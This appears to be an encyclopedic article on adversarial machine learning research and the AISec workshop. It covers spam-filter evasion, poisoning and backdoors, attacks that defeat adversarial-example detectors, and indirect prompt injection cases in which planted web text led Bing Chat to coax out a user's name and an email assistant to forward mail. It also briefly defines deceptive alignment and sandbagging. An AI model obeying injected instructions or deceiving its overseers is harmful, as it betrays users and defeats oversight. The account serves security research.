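# Workshops and conferences that joined security and machine learning research on adversarial attacks

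## How the two research communities publish, and the attacks they both study

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of ways to withstand those attacks. Such programs include spam filters trained on old messages, face recognition systems and chatbots. Someone usually stands to gain when one of them fails, and researchers study how that person would make it fail. Computer security researchers came to the subject from studying malware, spam and break-ins, where there is always an opponent, and machine learning researchers came mostly from studying how models learn and why they fail. The two groups publish at different conferences and judge papers by different customs. Workshops and invited meetings have brought them together since the late 2000s, as has a dedicated conference since 2023.

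### One spam filter, three attacks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. A linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold.

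Three words are enough to see how this goes wrong. The weights come from mail that people have already sorted. For each word, take the share of spam messages that contain it, divide by the share of legitimate messages that contain it, and take the logarithm to base 2:

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 1% | +3 |
| free | 20% | 5% | +2 |
| meeting | 5% | 20% | −2 |

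If the threshold is 4, the filter blocks a message offering "free pills", which scores 2 + 3 = 5. The spammer then adds the word "meeting" at the bottom, which lowers the score to 5 − 2 = 3, and the message arrives with the same offer in it. This is an **evasion attack**, which targets a finished model through its inputs. The altered message is an **adversarial example**, an input changed, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output.

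The percentages are invented, but Lowd and Meek (2005) tested the method in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using two filters they had trained on nearly half a million labelled Hotmail messages. With just under 290,000 features to weigh, one word seldom decides whether a message is blocked. In their naive Bayes filter, which computes its weights much as the table does, the single most helpful feature supplied about 13% of the change in score needed to get the median blocked message through. In their maximum-entropy filter, the figure was 63%. The maximum-entropy filter was also more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages, so a filter's accuracy in normal use did not show how far one well-chosen word could change its score for a message.

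An attacker can also tamper with the training mail. Lowd and Meek got their labels from volunteers, and they note that users may mislabel messages by accident or out of malice. A spammer with enough accounts could mark "pills" messages as legitimate until the word appears in 4% of legitimate mail, up from 1%. At the next retraining its weight would drop to +1, and "free pills" would score 3 and get through without any added words. This is a **poisoning attack**, one that alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning can also make the filter block legitimate mail. If spammers fill their messages with "meeting" and recipients correctly mark them as spam, the share of spam containing the word might rise from 5% to 40%, and its weight from −2 to +1. With the other weights unchanged, a pharmacist's note about a "pills meeting" would then score 4 instead of 1 and be blocked.

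A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A spammer could plant one by getting a batch of messages that all contain a word nobody else uses labelled as legitimate. Training then gives that word a weight of, say, −5, so that almost any message containing it gets through. The filter treats other mail as before, so testing it on ordinary messages doesn't reveal the backdoor. Biggio and Roli reproduce the best-known illustration, in which a corrupted network classifies a stop sign carrying a trigger as a speed-limit sign. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that the attacker must alter the training data first and the input later for this kind of backdoor to work. For systems that generate text, NIST adds prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material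 that a language model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

### Saying who the attacker is

Whether the three-word filter is secure depends on who is attacking it. A spammer who can read the weights needs to add only one word, while a spammer who knows nothing may add fifty and fail. Security researchers therefore specify a **threat model**, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) describes the concept as borrowed from information security.

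Biggio and Roli turn the three parts (goal, knowledge and capability) into an optimization problem. For a single message x it reads

x* = arg max A(x′, θ), over all x′ in Φ(x).

The attacker's goal becomes the function A, which measures how well an altered message x′ serves the attacker. For the spammer, a lower spam score is better. The capability becomes Φ(x), the set of alterations the attacker can make. Our spammer can add words but must leave the offer in. Knowledge becomes θ, which covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. For a spammer who has the table, the solution is to add "meeting".

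In a **white-box** attack, the attacker knows all four components. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that studying the case tests a system against the worst opponent it could meet. NIST also classes adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence they target, as white-box. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and see the answers. **Gray-box** attacks fall in between. Biggio and Roli question claims of zero knowledge, because someone attacking a malware detector must at least know what sort of evidence it uses. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches programs run.

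Lowd and Meek's experiments showed that spammers can get past a filter with fewer added words if they can send it test messages. Without feedback from the filter, adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained random words that they made a message look worse. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and with the right list, fewer than 150 of them got the median blocked message past either filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed about 30. To find these words, the spammer starts with one message the filter delivers and one it blocks, then changes the first toward the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word, so both are probably close to the threshold. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked version and lists any word that gets it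 delivered.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who can only query a linear filter can always get past it with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially. The attacker must start with one blocked message and one delivered message, and the proof counts every change equally.

A defence can look much stronger than it is when it is tested against a weak attack. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files, published in 2013, whose designers attacked it themselves and succeeded with only 0.025% of malicious samples. The designers attributed this low success rate to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues suspected that the attack was suited to linear models, so they built one that followed the gradient, the direction in which a model's output changes fastest, and it worked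 on nonlinear models. The detector's designers later used this new attack to show that PDF detectors of this type were vulnerable.

### Why conferences, and which ones

Computing researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, whereas most sciences rely on journals. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, advise universities that the field regards these conferences as equal or preferable to journals, and that many accept fewer than a fifth of submissions. In 1999 the US Computing Research Association gave three reasons for this practice in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. Conferences published papers sooner (in seven months, against one to two years for journals), let researchers present their work to peers, and obtained more reviews per paper (four or five, against two or three).

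Massimo Franceschet's 2010 analysis, *The Role of Conference Publications in CS*, found that conference papers made up 78% of publications on ten popular computing topics but averaged only 0.71 citations each, compared with 5.41 for journal papers. He counted selective and undemanding conferences together, which must have lowered the conference average. Security was the only one of the ten topics on which conference papers drew more citations than journal papers.

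Four security conferences matter most, by the count of a ranking kept at EURECOM, a French engineering school:

- the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS)
- the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P)
- the USENIX Security Symposium
- the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS)

Berger's *Computer Science Rankings*, which scores universities by their papers at selective conferences, tracks the same four. The three leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

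These three are part of a very large field. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used Berger's data to count about 21,400 papers at artificial intelligence conferences in 2024. They estimate that faculty members publish more than 4.5 papers each per year, over twice the rate elsewhere in computing. NeurIPS alone drew 13,307 people that year. In their account, acceptance means that the community has recognized the work, so careers depend on it.

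The two communities publish papers through a similar process. For its August 2027 symposium, USENIX had authors register a title and author list on August 18, 2026 and submit the paper a week later. A program committee of other researchers reads the submissions. The weakest were due for rejection on October 6. The remaining authors had a week in November to answer the reviewers, and decisions were due on December 3. Accepted authors then revise, sometimes under a committee member called a shepherd, and submit a final version for the proceedings, the formal published volume. A second round opens in January, and the proceedings include papers from both rounds. NeurIPS ran a single round for 2026, with papers due on May 6 and decisions on September 24.

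Authors may not submit a paper to more than one journal or venue with proceedings at a time. IEEE S&P automatically rejects any paper that breaks this rule, and it requires authors to document any overlap with their earlier publications.

### Workshops, and what it costs to publish in one

A workshop is a smaller meeting, usually a day long, attached to a conference and run by its own organizers with their own call for papers. NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops for 2026. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues write that workshops are for discussing work in progress and forming communities around a shared interest. This makes them the natural place for two fields to meet. They are also easy to start, because the organizers don't need the whole field to agree on what it should value.

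All NeurIPS workshop papers are **non-archival**, meaning that authors present them and may post them online, but they don't appear in proceedings. Authors can still submit the same paper to a main conference, since the ban on duplicate submissions at IEEE S&P covers only journals and venues with proceedings. They therefore risk little by showing a strong result early, but a hiring committee would give them little credit for the workshop paper, and people will probably cite the later conference version.

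AISec, the artificial intelligence and security workshop held with CCS, is instead **archival**, meaning that its papers count as formal publications. ACM published the 2017 volume with an ISBN and page numbers, according to the *10th AISec@CCS 2017* entry in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Researchers normally cannot publish an AISec paper again at CCS or NeurIPS. They can build a larger paper on it, but they have to declare the overlap, and reviewers may ask how much is new. Anyone who thinks a result could get into a main conference therefore has a reason to hold it back from an archival workshop.

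### The gap as the AISec organizers saw it

Battista Biggio, David Freeman, Brad Miller and Arunesh Sinha organized AISec in 2017. In their two-page summary, *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)* (2017), they wrote that security researchers often used machine learning and learning researchers built the techniques, but "neither community devotes much attention to the other". Security researchers usually regarded learning components as "black-box solvers". Unlike in "black-box attack", "black-box" here means that the researchers could have looked inside the components but mostly did not. Learning researchers seldom considered security or privacy when designing an algorithm.

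The organizers seem to have overstated the neglect, perhaps because they were promoting a workshop. By 2018 Biggio and Roli could count more than 150 preprints from the previous two years on countermeasures to adversarial examples. But their history supports the complaint in another way, because so much of the work was done twice. Around 2013 two teams independently found that following a model's gradient produces adversarial examples. Biggio's team wanted to know how an attacker would evade spam and malware detectors. Christian Szegedy's team was trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the picture, but found that it took almost no change.

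Each community's starting point influenced what it measured. Szegedy's team was studying how unstable networks are, so it looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change if a larger one works more reliably and still goes unnoticed. They also list techniques that security researchers had used before deep learning researchers rediscovered them, such as developing an attack on a stand-in model and then using it against the real target.

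Researchers also use the word "targeted" in different ways. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack aimed at particular inputs, such as one user's mail, while other researchers use it for an attack that forces a particular wrong answer. NIST's 2025 taxonomy was meant to give both communities a common language, but it still contains both meanings, the first under poisoning and the second under evasion.

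## The AISec workshop at ACM CCS, 2008 to 2026

Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon, both security researchers, ran the first AISec workshop alongside CCS in Alexandria, Virginia, in October 2008. Rubinstein (2011), in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, gave its original mission as "collaboration and cross-pollination" between researchers in security and privacy and researchers in artificial intelligence. Nine years after the first workshop, in 2017, the organizers complained that the two communities ignored each other.

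Balfanz and Staddon received 20 submissions and accepted nine: seven research papers and two position papers, which argue for a view or set out open problems. The subjects included access control, malware and reputation systems. In one paper listed in dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008*, Waseem Daher and Ran Canetti presented a generalized captcha, a puzzle that people can solve and programs supposedly can't. In another, Patrick Kelley and colleagues described software that learns security and privacy policies under its user's control. *Open problems in the security of learning*, a position paper by Marco Barreno and seven colleagues, addressed the security of the learning itself, which later became the subject of most of the programme.

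AISec stayed small for a decade. ACM's proceedings page, *AISec '24* (2024), lists figures for nine editions between 2008 and 2018. The organizers accepted 9 to 12 papers for each of these editions. Submissions rose from 15 in 2010 to 38 in 2016, so the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 32%. In 2024, the organizers accepted 18 of 72 submissions, or 25%.

A one-day meeting has room for only about a dozen full talks, which probably explains why the number of papers changed so little for so long. More recent organizers have given every paper a poster, but only a few papers get a short talk. They accepted 21 papers in 2023, 24 in 2025 and 39 in 2026.

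### From learning as a tool to learning as a target

AISec included work on attacks against machine learning from its early years. *Adversarial machine learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) expanded an invited talk from the 2010 workshop into a taxonomy of attacks. Other papers in 2011 covered ranking intrusion alerts and finding an attacker's best route into a system. At the 2017 workshop, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that they could defeat ten detectors of adversarial examples. Most papers in 2018 still treated machine learning as a tool for other security tasks.

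The table classifies the papers from five editions. A paper counts as work on learning systems if its main subject is an attack on such a system, a way to protect one, or a test of how well one resists attack or keeps its data private. It counts as learning for security if it uses learning for another purpose, such as finding malware or breaking captchas. An attack on a learned malware detector therefore counts as work on learning systems. The 2026 figures follow the organizers' own division of the programme.

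| Edition | Papers | Learning for security | Work on learning systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2023 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| 2024 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 2026 | 39 | 15 | 24 |

Two or three papers in 2023, and as many in 2025, could go either way, but moving them would not change the direction.

The six papers on learning for security in ACM's *AISec ’18* (2018) are typical of the older interests. They described models trained to find software bugs (two papers), spot devices used for fraud, recognize malicious web certificates, identify programmers from their code, and solve image captchas. The other three papers covered evasion attacks. Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech detectors and found all the techniques brittle against typos, altered word boundaries and added innocuous words. Lowd and Meek had also added innocuous words to get past spam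 filters.

Yali Du and colleagues questioned the usual requirement that an adversarial example look like some original picture. In many attacks nobody cares what the picture looks like, so they started from a plain gray image. They could make a standard image classifier assign it any label they chose, with 1,701 queries on average. Their objection is the one Biggio and Roli made to minimal changes, applied to an attacker who has no original to preserve. The third team, Mohammad Hashemi, Greg Cusack and Eric Keller, trained a stand-in model to get around four defences that hid their gradients.

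In his keynote that year, Nicolas Papernot applied Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for designing secure computer systems to machine learning. One principle calls for fail-safe defaults, and Papernot argued that a learning system can't have them unless something checks its inputs. He also proposed keeping reliable records of compromise, so that researchers could find out how much attackers actually exploit weaknesses in learning systems.

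By 2023 about three quarters of the papers were on learning systems. Part of the rise came from a session on privacy-preserving learning, which had no equivalent in the 2018 programme and contained six of the 21 papers in the *16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023). Without those six, the share is still 10 out of 15, twice that of 2018. The session titles understate the change, because three of the six papers listed under machine learning for cybersecurity attacked or hardened detectors of malware or phishing pages.

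One of the 2023 papers shows what a security researcher's question can add to a learning researcher's defence. The defence is a certifier, which guarantees some of a model's predictions against a given kind of tampering. When it can't give the guarantee, it declines to predict and a fallback, sometimes a person, takes over. Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz (abstract in the ACM proceedings, 2023) asked what happens if an attacker wants the model to decline. By poisoning 1% of the training data, they could plant a trigger that made it decline up to 100% of inputs. Even if all the certifier's guarantees were sound, the system would then be useless, because the fallback would have to handle every input.

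Language models changed the programme again. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues won the 2023 best paper award for their work on indirect prompt injection, the only paper on prompt injection at the workshop that year. AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) also lists one paper on the subject, and its *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) lists three, plus two on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to disregard its safety training.

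The number of papers on learning for security then recovered, from three in 2024 to eight in 2025 and 15 in 2026. A likely reason is that language models can now do security work themselves. In 2025, for instance, Mohamed Amine El yagouby and colleagues presented a framework for measuring how well language models exploit known software vulnerabilities. Reviewers' preferences may also have changed. They gave the 2024 award to a method for copying a model by querying it and the 2025 award to research on detecting phishing email, though one award a year is weak evidence of a change.

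Almost none of this appeared in the calls for papers. AISec (2017) listed topics under three headings: theory related to security, security applications, and security-related AI problems. The 2025 organizers kept all three headings and most of the topics under them, including spam detection and captcha design.

### Who ran the workshop

Balfanz and Staddon edited the proceedings for two years, and then some of the workshop's contributors became editors. dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* lists Rachel Greenstadt, a co-author of the other 2008 position paper, as sole editor in 2010 and one of four editors in 2011. Benjamin Rubinstein and Blaine Nelson had both worked on *Open problems in the security of learning*. Rubinstein co-edited the 2011 and 2014 volumes, and Nelson co-edited the 2013 volume.

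From 2017, most of the editors were known for attacking learning systems, and they publish at both security and machine learning conferences. Biggio was an editor from 2017 to 2019, and Carlini in 2019 and 2021. Xinyun Chen was an editor from 2022 to 2024, alongside Florian Tramèr in 2022 and 2023 and Matthew Jagielski of Google in 2024. Every year from 2017 to 2024 except 2020, the University of Cagliari in Sardinia supplied an editor: first Biggio, then Ambra Demontis, then Maura Pintor.

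The editors in this list were not always workshop chairs. The 2017 editors include Bhavani Thuraisingham, who is not among the four organizers named in the call. The editors listed for 2012 and 2020 appear in no other year, so they may have been officers of CCS as a whole. These discrepancies don't affect the overall change, since several of the later names recur.

The program committee grew faster than the number of presentations. It had 29 members in 2017, 60 in 2023 and more than 140 in 2026. Of the 2017 members, 11 worked at companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

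### What archival proceedings gave authors and cost them

AISec papers are formally published in the ACM Digital Library and can run to ten double-column pages, plus two for appendices. In 2026 authors submitted by July 24 and received decisions on September 9, less than seven weeks later. USENIX Security's timetable for its August 2027 symposium had authors waiting about 14 weeks. A doctoral student who needs to publish soon might reasonably prefer the workshop, and its 25% acceptance rate would give the paper some standing.

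Some of the speed comes from omitting the authors' response to reviews. The 2017 timetable scheduled this response four days before the decisions. The timetables for 2024, 2025 and 2026 don't include it, so authors have no scheduled chance before the decisions to point out that a reviewer has misread a proof or an experiment.

The larger drawback, common to all archival venues, is that the paper can't appear again at a main conference. AISec used to offer ways around this. In 2017 the organizers also invited presentation-only papers and five-minute "lightning round" talks on unfinished work, which required only a 200-word description. They could also offer a lightning talk for an interesting paper they had rejected. By 2024 the call no longer included either option. The 2026 organizers state that papers of every type are archival. One author must also attend and present, or the paper is left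 out.

It is hard to tell how much good work archival status kept away, because papers held back for CCS or NeurIPS don't appear in the workshop's records. It didn't put off everyone with a strong result, since the 2011 taxonomy, the paper that broke ten detectors and the paper on indirect prompt injection all came out at AISec. Losing the presentation-only option probably mattered most to machine learning researchers, who were used to non-archival workshops, so dropping it was an odd choice for a workshop meant to bring them in.

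### The 2026 edition in The Hague

The *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) met on November 15, with the day split by subject. The morning covered AI used in security and privacy, with 15 posters, and the afternoon covered the security and privacy of AI, with 24. Each half also had a keynote and four ten-minute spotlight talks. The organizers chose the spotlights for potential impact and significance to the AISec community, whereas in 2025 they had chosen them by review score and novelty.

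Some of the morning's work on AI for security also concerned the security of AI. Boris Köpf of Microsoft gave the morning keynote on information-flow control, which labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy they are and enforces fixed rules about where they may go. He proposed it as a way to stop AI agents from leaking data or obeying instructions hidden in what they read. Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese won the morning's distinguished paper award for using prompt injection against attackers who rely on language models. Their technique defends a computer network by attacking a learning system. Under the counting rule used for the earlier editions, their paper would probably count among the afternoon's 24, so the organizers' figure of 15 papers on AI for security may be somewhat high.

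In 2026 the workshop added a category for papers that propose a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing systems. Authors had to submit a working link to the benchmark with the paper or face rejection. For other papers, the organizers only encouraged authors to share code and data. Both runners-up for the distinguished paper awards presented benchmarks. Shane Caldwell and colleagues built ScopeBench to test whether agents under pressure to reach a goal stay within the agreed limits of a security exercise. Debeshee Das and colleagues, including Tramèr and Wagner, built Trojan Hippo Bench for attacks that persist in an agent's memory.

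The call also gained a heading for AI safety and trustworthiness, where the year before there had been a single line on the safety and ethics of generative AI. Its topics include:

- specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions and defeats their purpose
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check
- deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in order to hide other aims
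- sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities

Work on sandbagging doesn't fit the usual threat model well, because a sandbagging model may have no attacker behind it. Security researchers who study it have to treat the model itself as the adversary, and they can't assume they know its objective.

AI tools had also become part of writing and reviewing the papers. Every author had to add a paragraph declaring whether and how far they had used generative AI. They could use it for code, data or prose within ACM's policies. Reviewers had to declare their use too, and the organizers warned them that giving an AI tool any part of a submission could break the confidentiality of peer review. The organizers also wrote a program that uses fixed metrics to award distinctions to helpful reviewers. They published its code and specified that it runs without a language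 model.

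## Three AISec papers: a taxonomy, ten broken detectors and indirect prompt injection

Security and machine learning researchers both took up three AISec papers in particular: a 2011 taxonomy of attacks, a 2017 study that defeated ten detectors of adversarial examples, and the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection. Researchers still describe attacks much as the first paper did and still repeat the advice of the second, and criminals have begun building tools for the attack in the third. The papers' results on specific systems are now dated, since they concern a spam filter from the 2000s, classifiers for tiny pictures, and the first Bing Chat.

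### Sorting attacks along three axes

The taxonomy began at Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, presented an early version at an ACM security symposium in 2006. Huang and colleagues brought it to AISec with two detailed case studies. Its three axes are:

- influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and sends inputs to the finished model or probes it for information
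- security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information
- specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, and many attacks fall in between

When a spammer adds "meeting" to get an offer past the three-word filter, the attack is exploratory, because it doesn't touch training, and it violates integrity. It is also indiscriminate if the spammer doesn't care which spam gets through. Huang and colleagues noted that known attacks on working spam filters tended to be exploratory attacks on integrity, so they tried a different combination.

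They designed a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a filter that also scores messages word by word. The attack poisons the filter in the way that got the pharmacist's note blocked, but uses a whole dictionary instead of the single word "meeting". Once enough legitimate mail has gone missing, the user switches the filter off and sees all the spam. This attack is causative and indiscriminate, and it violates availability. In a targeted version, a business could stop a competitor from receiving a customer's order by sending only the words it expects the order to contain.

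The attack works because most words are rare. A few attack messages barely change the score of a common word, which has appeared in a lot of mail, but they can shift the score of a rare word, which has appeared in very little. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message, but that message will probably contain several rare words, and the attacker has poisoned them all. Huang and colleagues found both versions highly effective when attack messages made up a small percentage of the training mail.

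They did not pursue attacks in which users mark spam as legitimate, because it is hard to trick people into doing that with their own mail. They conceded that webmail is different, since many account holders may themselves be malicious. The taxonomy shows which attacks are conceivable, but someone who knows the application has to work out which are practical.

In the other case study, a detector learned what normal traffic on a large network looked like and flagged departures from it. An attacker who planned to flood one route could send junk traffic along it while the detector was training. A 10% average increase in traffic raised the share of floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. An attacker could also start with very little junk and send more each week, so that each week's detector learned to accept the next week's junk.

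The paper's approach suited a security workshop. It models learning as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker then picks a way to corrupt the data. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography against relying on unrealistic secrecy, Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They also warn that assuming the attacker knows everything may make the analysis too pessimistic. Much of the paper retells the group's earlier experiments, which might have counted against it at a conference that prized novelty.

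Machine learning researchers could also find the taxonomy outside AISec, because the journal *Machine Learning* had already published a version of it in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied the same method to a standard learning algorithm. It assumes that the attacker knows the training data, which it describes as generally unrealistic but justifies as a worst case.

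The 2025 NIST taxonomy still divides attackers' goals into availability, integrity and privacy, according to slides by its lead author, Vassilev. For systems that generate content, it adds misuse. The taxonomy's other dimensions are the stage of learning and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. "Poisoning" and "evasion" have largely replaced "causative" and "exploratory". Specificity is no longer a separate dimension, which may be one reason "targeted" still has two meanings.

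### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

By 2017 many researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples, having given up on making networks classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, all about a year old or less. Two of the papers had appeared at ICLR, one of them in the workshop track. Carlini and Wagner cite the other five, which contained eight of the ten detectors, only as preprints. Their study is therefore better evidence of how researchers tested their own defences than of how well reviewers judged them.

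The tests used small images from MNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits in grey, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Carlini and Wagner measured distortion, the size of the change to an image, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST, fooling an unprotected network took an average distortion of 2.05.

They tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge, which they took from a 2013 paper by Biggio, Nelson and others:

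- a zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector
- a perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters
- a limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owners trained it, but has neither the detector nor the exact training data

Any useful detector should catch the first attacker. To simulate the third attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, attacked a stand-in model trained on one half, and tried the resulting images on a model trained on the other.

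Their basic attack starts from an image x and looks for the altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term keeps the change small. The second contains a loss function, ℓ, which falls as the network comes closer to giving the label t that the attacker wants:

ℓ(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, so the loss compares t's score with the highest score among the other labels. The constant κ sets how far t's score must exceed that score before the loss stops falling, and c balances the two terms. The attack changes the image step by step to lower the total.

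An attacker who knows about the detector needs a loss that includes it. For detectors built as a second network, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one scorer, G, with an extra label meaning "adversarial". The ordinary labels keep their scores, and the extra label scores (D + 1) times the highest of them, where D is the detector's output and is positive when it flags the image as adversarial. If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra label scores 15 and wins when D is 0.5, but scores 5 and loses when D is −0.5. An image that G assigns to label t has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so they could run the old attack on G.

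| Proposed by | How the detector worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (preprint) | Gave the classifier an extra label for adversarial examples | MNIST distortion rose only to 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues (preprint) | Trained a second network to recognize altered images | MNIST distortion rose only to 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues (ICLR) | Trained a second network on the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227, still invisible |
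| Hendrycks and Gimpel (ICLR workshop track) | Looked for unusual statistical components in the image | Never worked on CIFAR-10, and avoidable on MNIST |
| Bhagoji and colleagues (preprint) | Kept only the image's main statistical components | Less robust than an ordinary unprotected network |
| Li and Li (preprint) | Looked for unusual components in the inner layers | Rejected 92% of natural MNIST images |
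| Grosse and colleagues (same preprint) | Compared whole batches of images statistically | Missed even the zero-knowledge attack |
| Feinman and colleagues (preprint) | Checked how close an image was to training images, as the network represents them | MNIST distortion rose to 3.81, but the detector failed on CIFAR-10 |
| Feinman and colleagues (same preprint) | Switched off random parts of the network and checked whether its answer changed | MNIST distortion rose to 3.68, and CIFAR-10 distortion fivefold |
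| Li and Li (same preprint) | Blurred the image first | No extra distortion needed |

Like the PDF detector of 2013, some of these detectors had looked good because they were tested against weak attacks. The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of adversarial examples made with two simple methods. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

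Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector found a real difference between natural and altered images, but the difference was specific to MNIST. The border of an MNIST image is almost always pure black, and the attacks left faint traces there. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

Carlini and Wagner considered the random-switching detector the only one they had not completely broken, because it was about as hard to attack as a model whose parameters are unknown. Their first attack, which used the combined scorer, left the detector still catching 60% of adversarial examples, a result that could have been mistaken for a partly successful defence. They traced the failure to their loss function, whose values varied too widely for any choice of c to work. They then fixed many random versions of the network and added up the losses on all of them.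 The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, and the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner used these cases to advise designers of defences. They recommended using the strongest known attacks, showing that an attacker who knows the defence also fails, and testing on more than MNIST. They also wanted designers to report how many natural images a detector flags along with how many attacks it catches, preferably with the detector set to flag 1% of natural images. Finally, they asked designers to release their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done even when asked. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

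Papers that break existing defences without offering a new one are normal in security, where a system has to survive an opponent who knows how it works. AISec put the paper on the ten broken detectors in a deep learning session that, according to DBLP, also included a paper proposing new defences. Machine learning researchers later adopted adaptive attacks as a test for image defences, though many published defences continued to fail it.

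In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers largely dropped the test again when they turned to language models. Researchers tested most new defences only against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or a general-purpose attack that nobody had adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. They call this evaluation practice "strictly worse" than that of a decade earlier.

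Their own tests also show that the 2017 advice should be extended to include human attackers when the target is a language model. A simple program finds adversarial images far better than a person can, but in 2025 people were still better than programs at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers alongside their automated attacks.

### When data turns into instructions

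Many of those defences were meant to stop prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any web page or email it has fetched as a single sequence of tokens (pieces of text). Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which part is an order (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). An attacker can therefore give the model orders without taking part in the conversation, by putting them in text the model will fetch.

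Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this indirect prompt injection. (The AISec proceedings list Abdelnabi first.) They compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code. They then looked for a counterpart to each of the consequences that security researchers already knew from untrusted code: data theft, fraud, break-ins, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

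They tested three kinds of application. The first was a set of mock assistants, built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, that could search, read web pages, handle email and store notes. The second was Bing Chat, which they attacked with text hidden in web pages. They kept those pages on their own computers so that nobody else would come across them. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

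In one test, Bing Chat read a page that told it to get the user's real name. It asked the user, who was posing as a journalist, friendly questions about work and then offered a link containing the name he had given. The page specified only the goal, and the model chose how to persuade him. Bing Chat also accepted instructions from a page that it would have blocked if a user had typed them. A mock email assistant forwarded an injected message to everyone in the address book. Another assistant saved the injection in its notes and followed it again when it reread them in a later session. Copilot was harder to attack, and injections were much less effective inside larger programs.

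The paper contains no success rates. Greshake and colleagues explained that rates are hard to measure in open-ended conversations, but reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Reviewers at a main machine learning conference might well have asked for numbers, but in security a few working demonstrations against a real product can be enough to establish a new kind of vulnerability. The group also followed security practice by reporting its findings to OpenAI and Microsoft.

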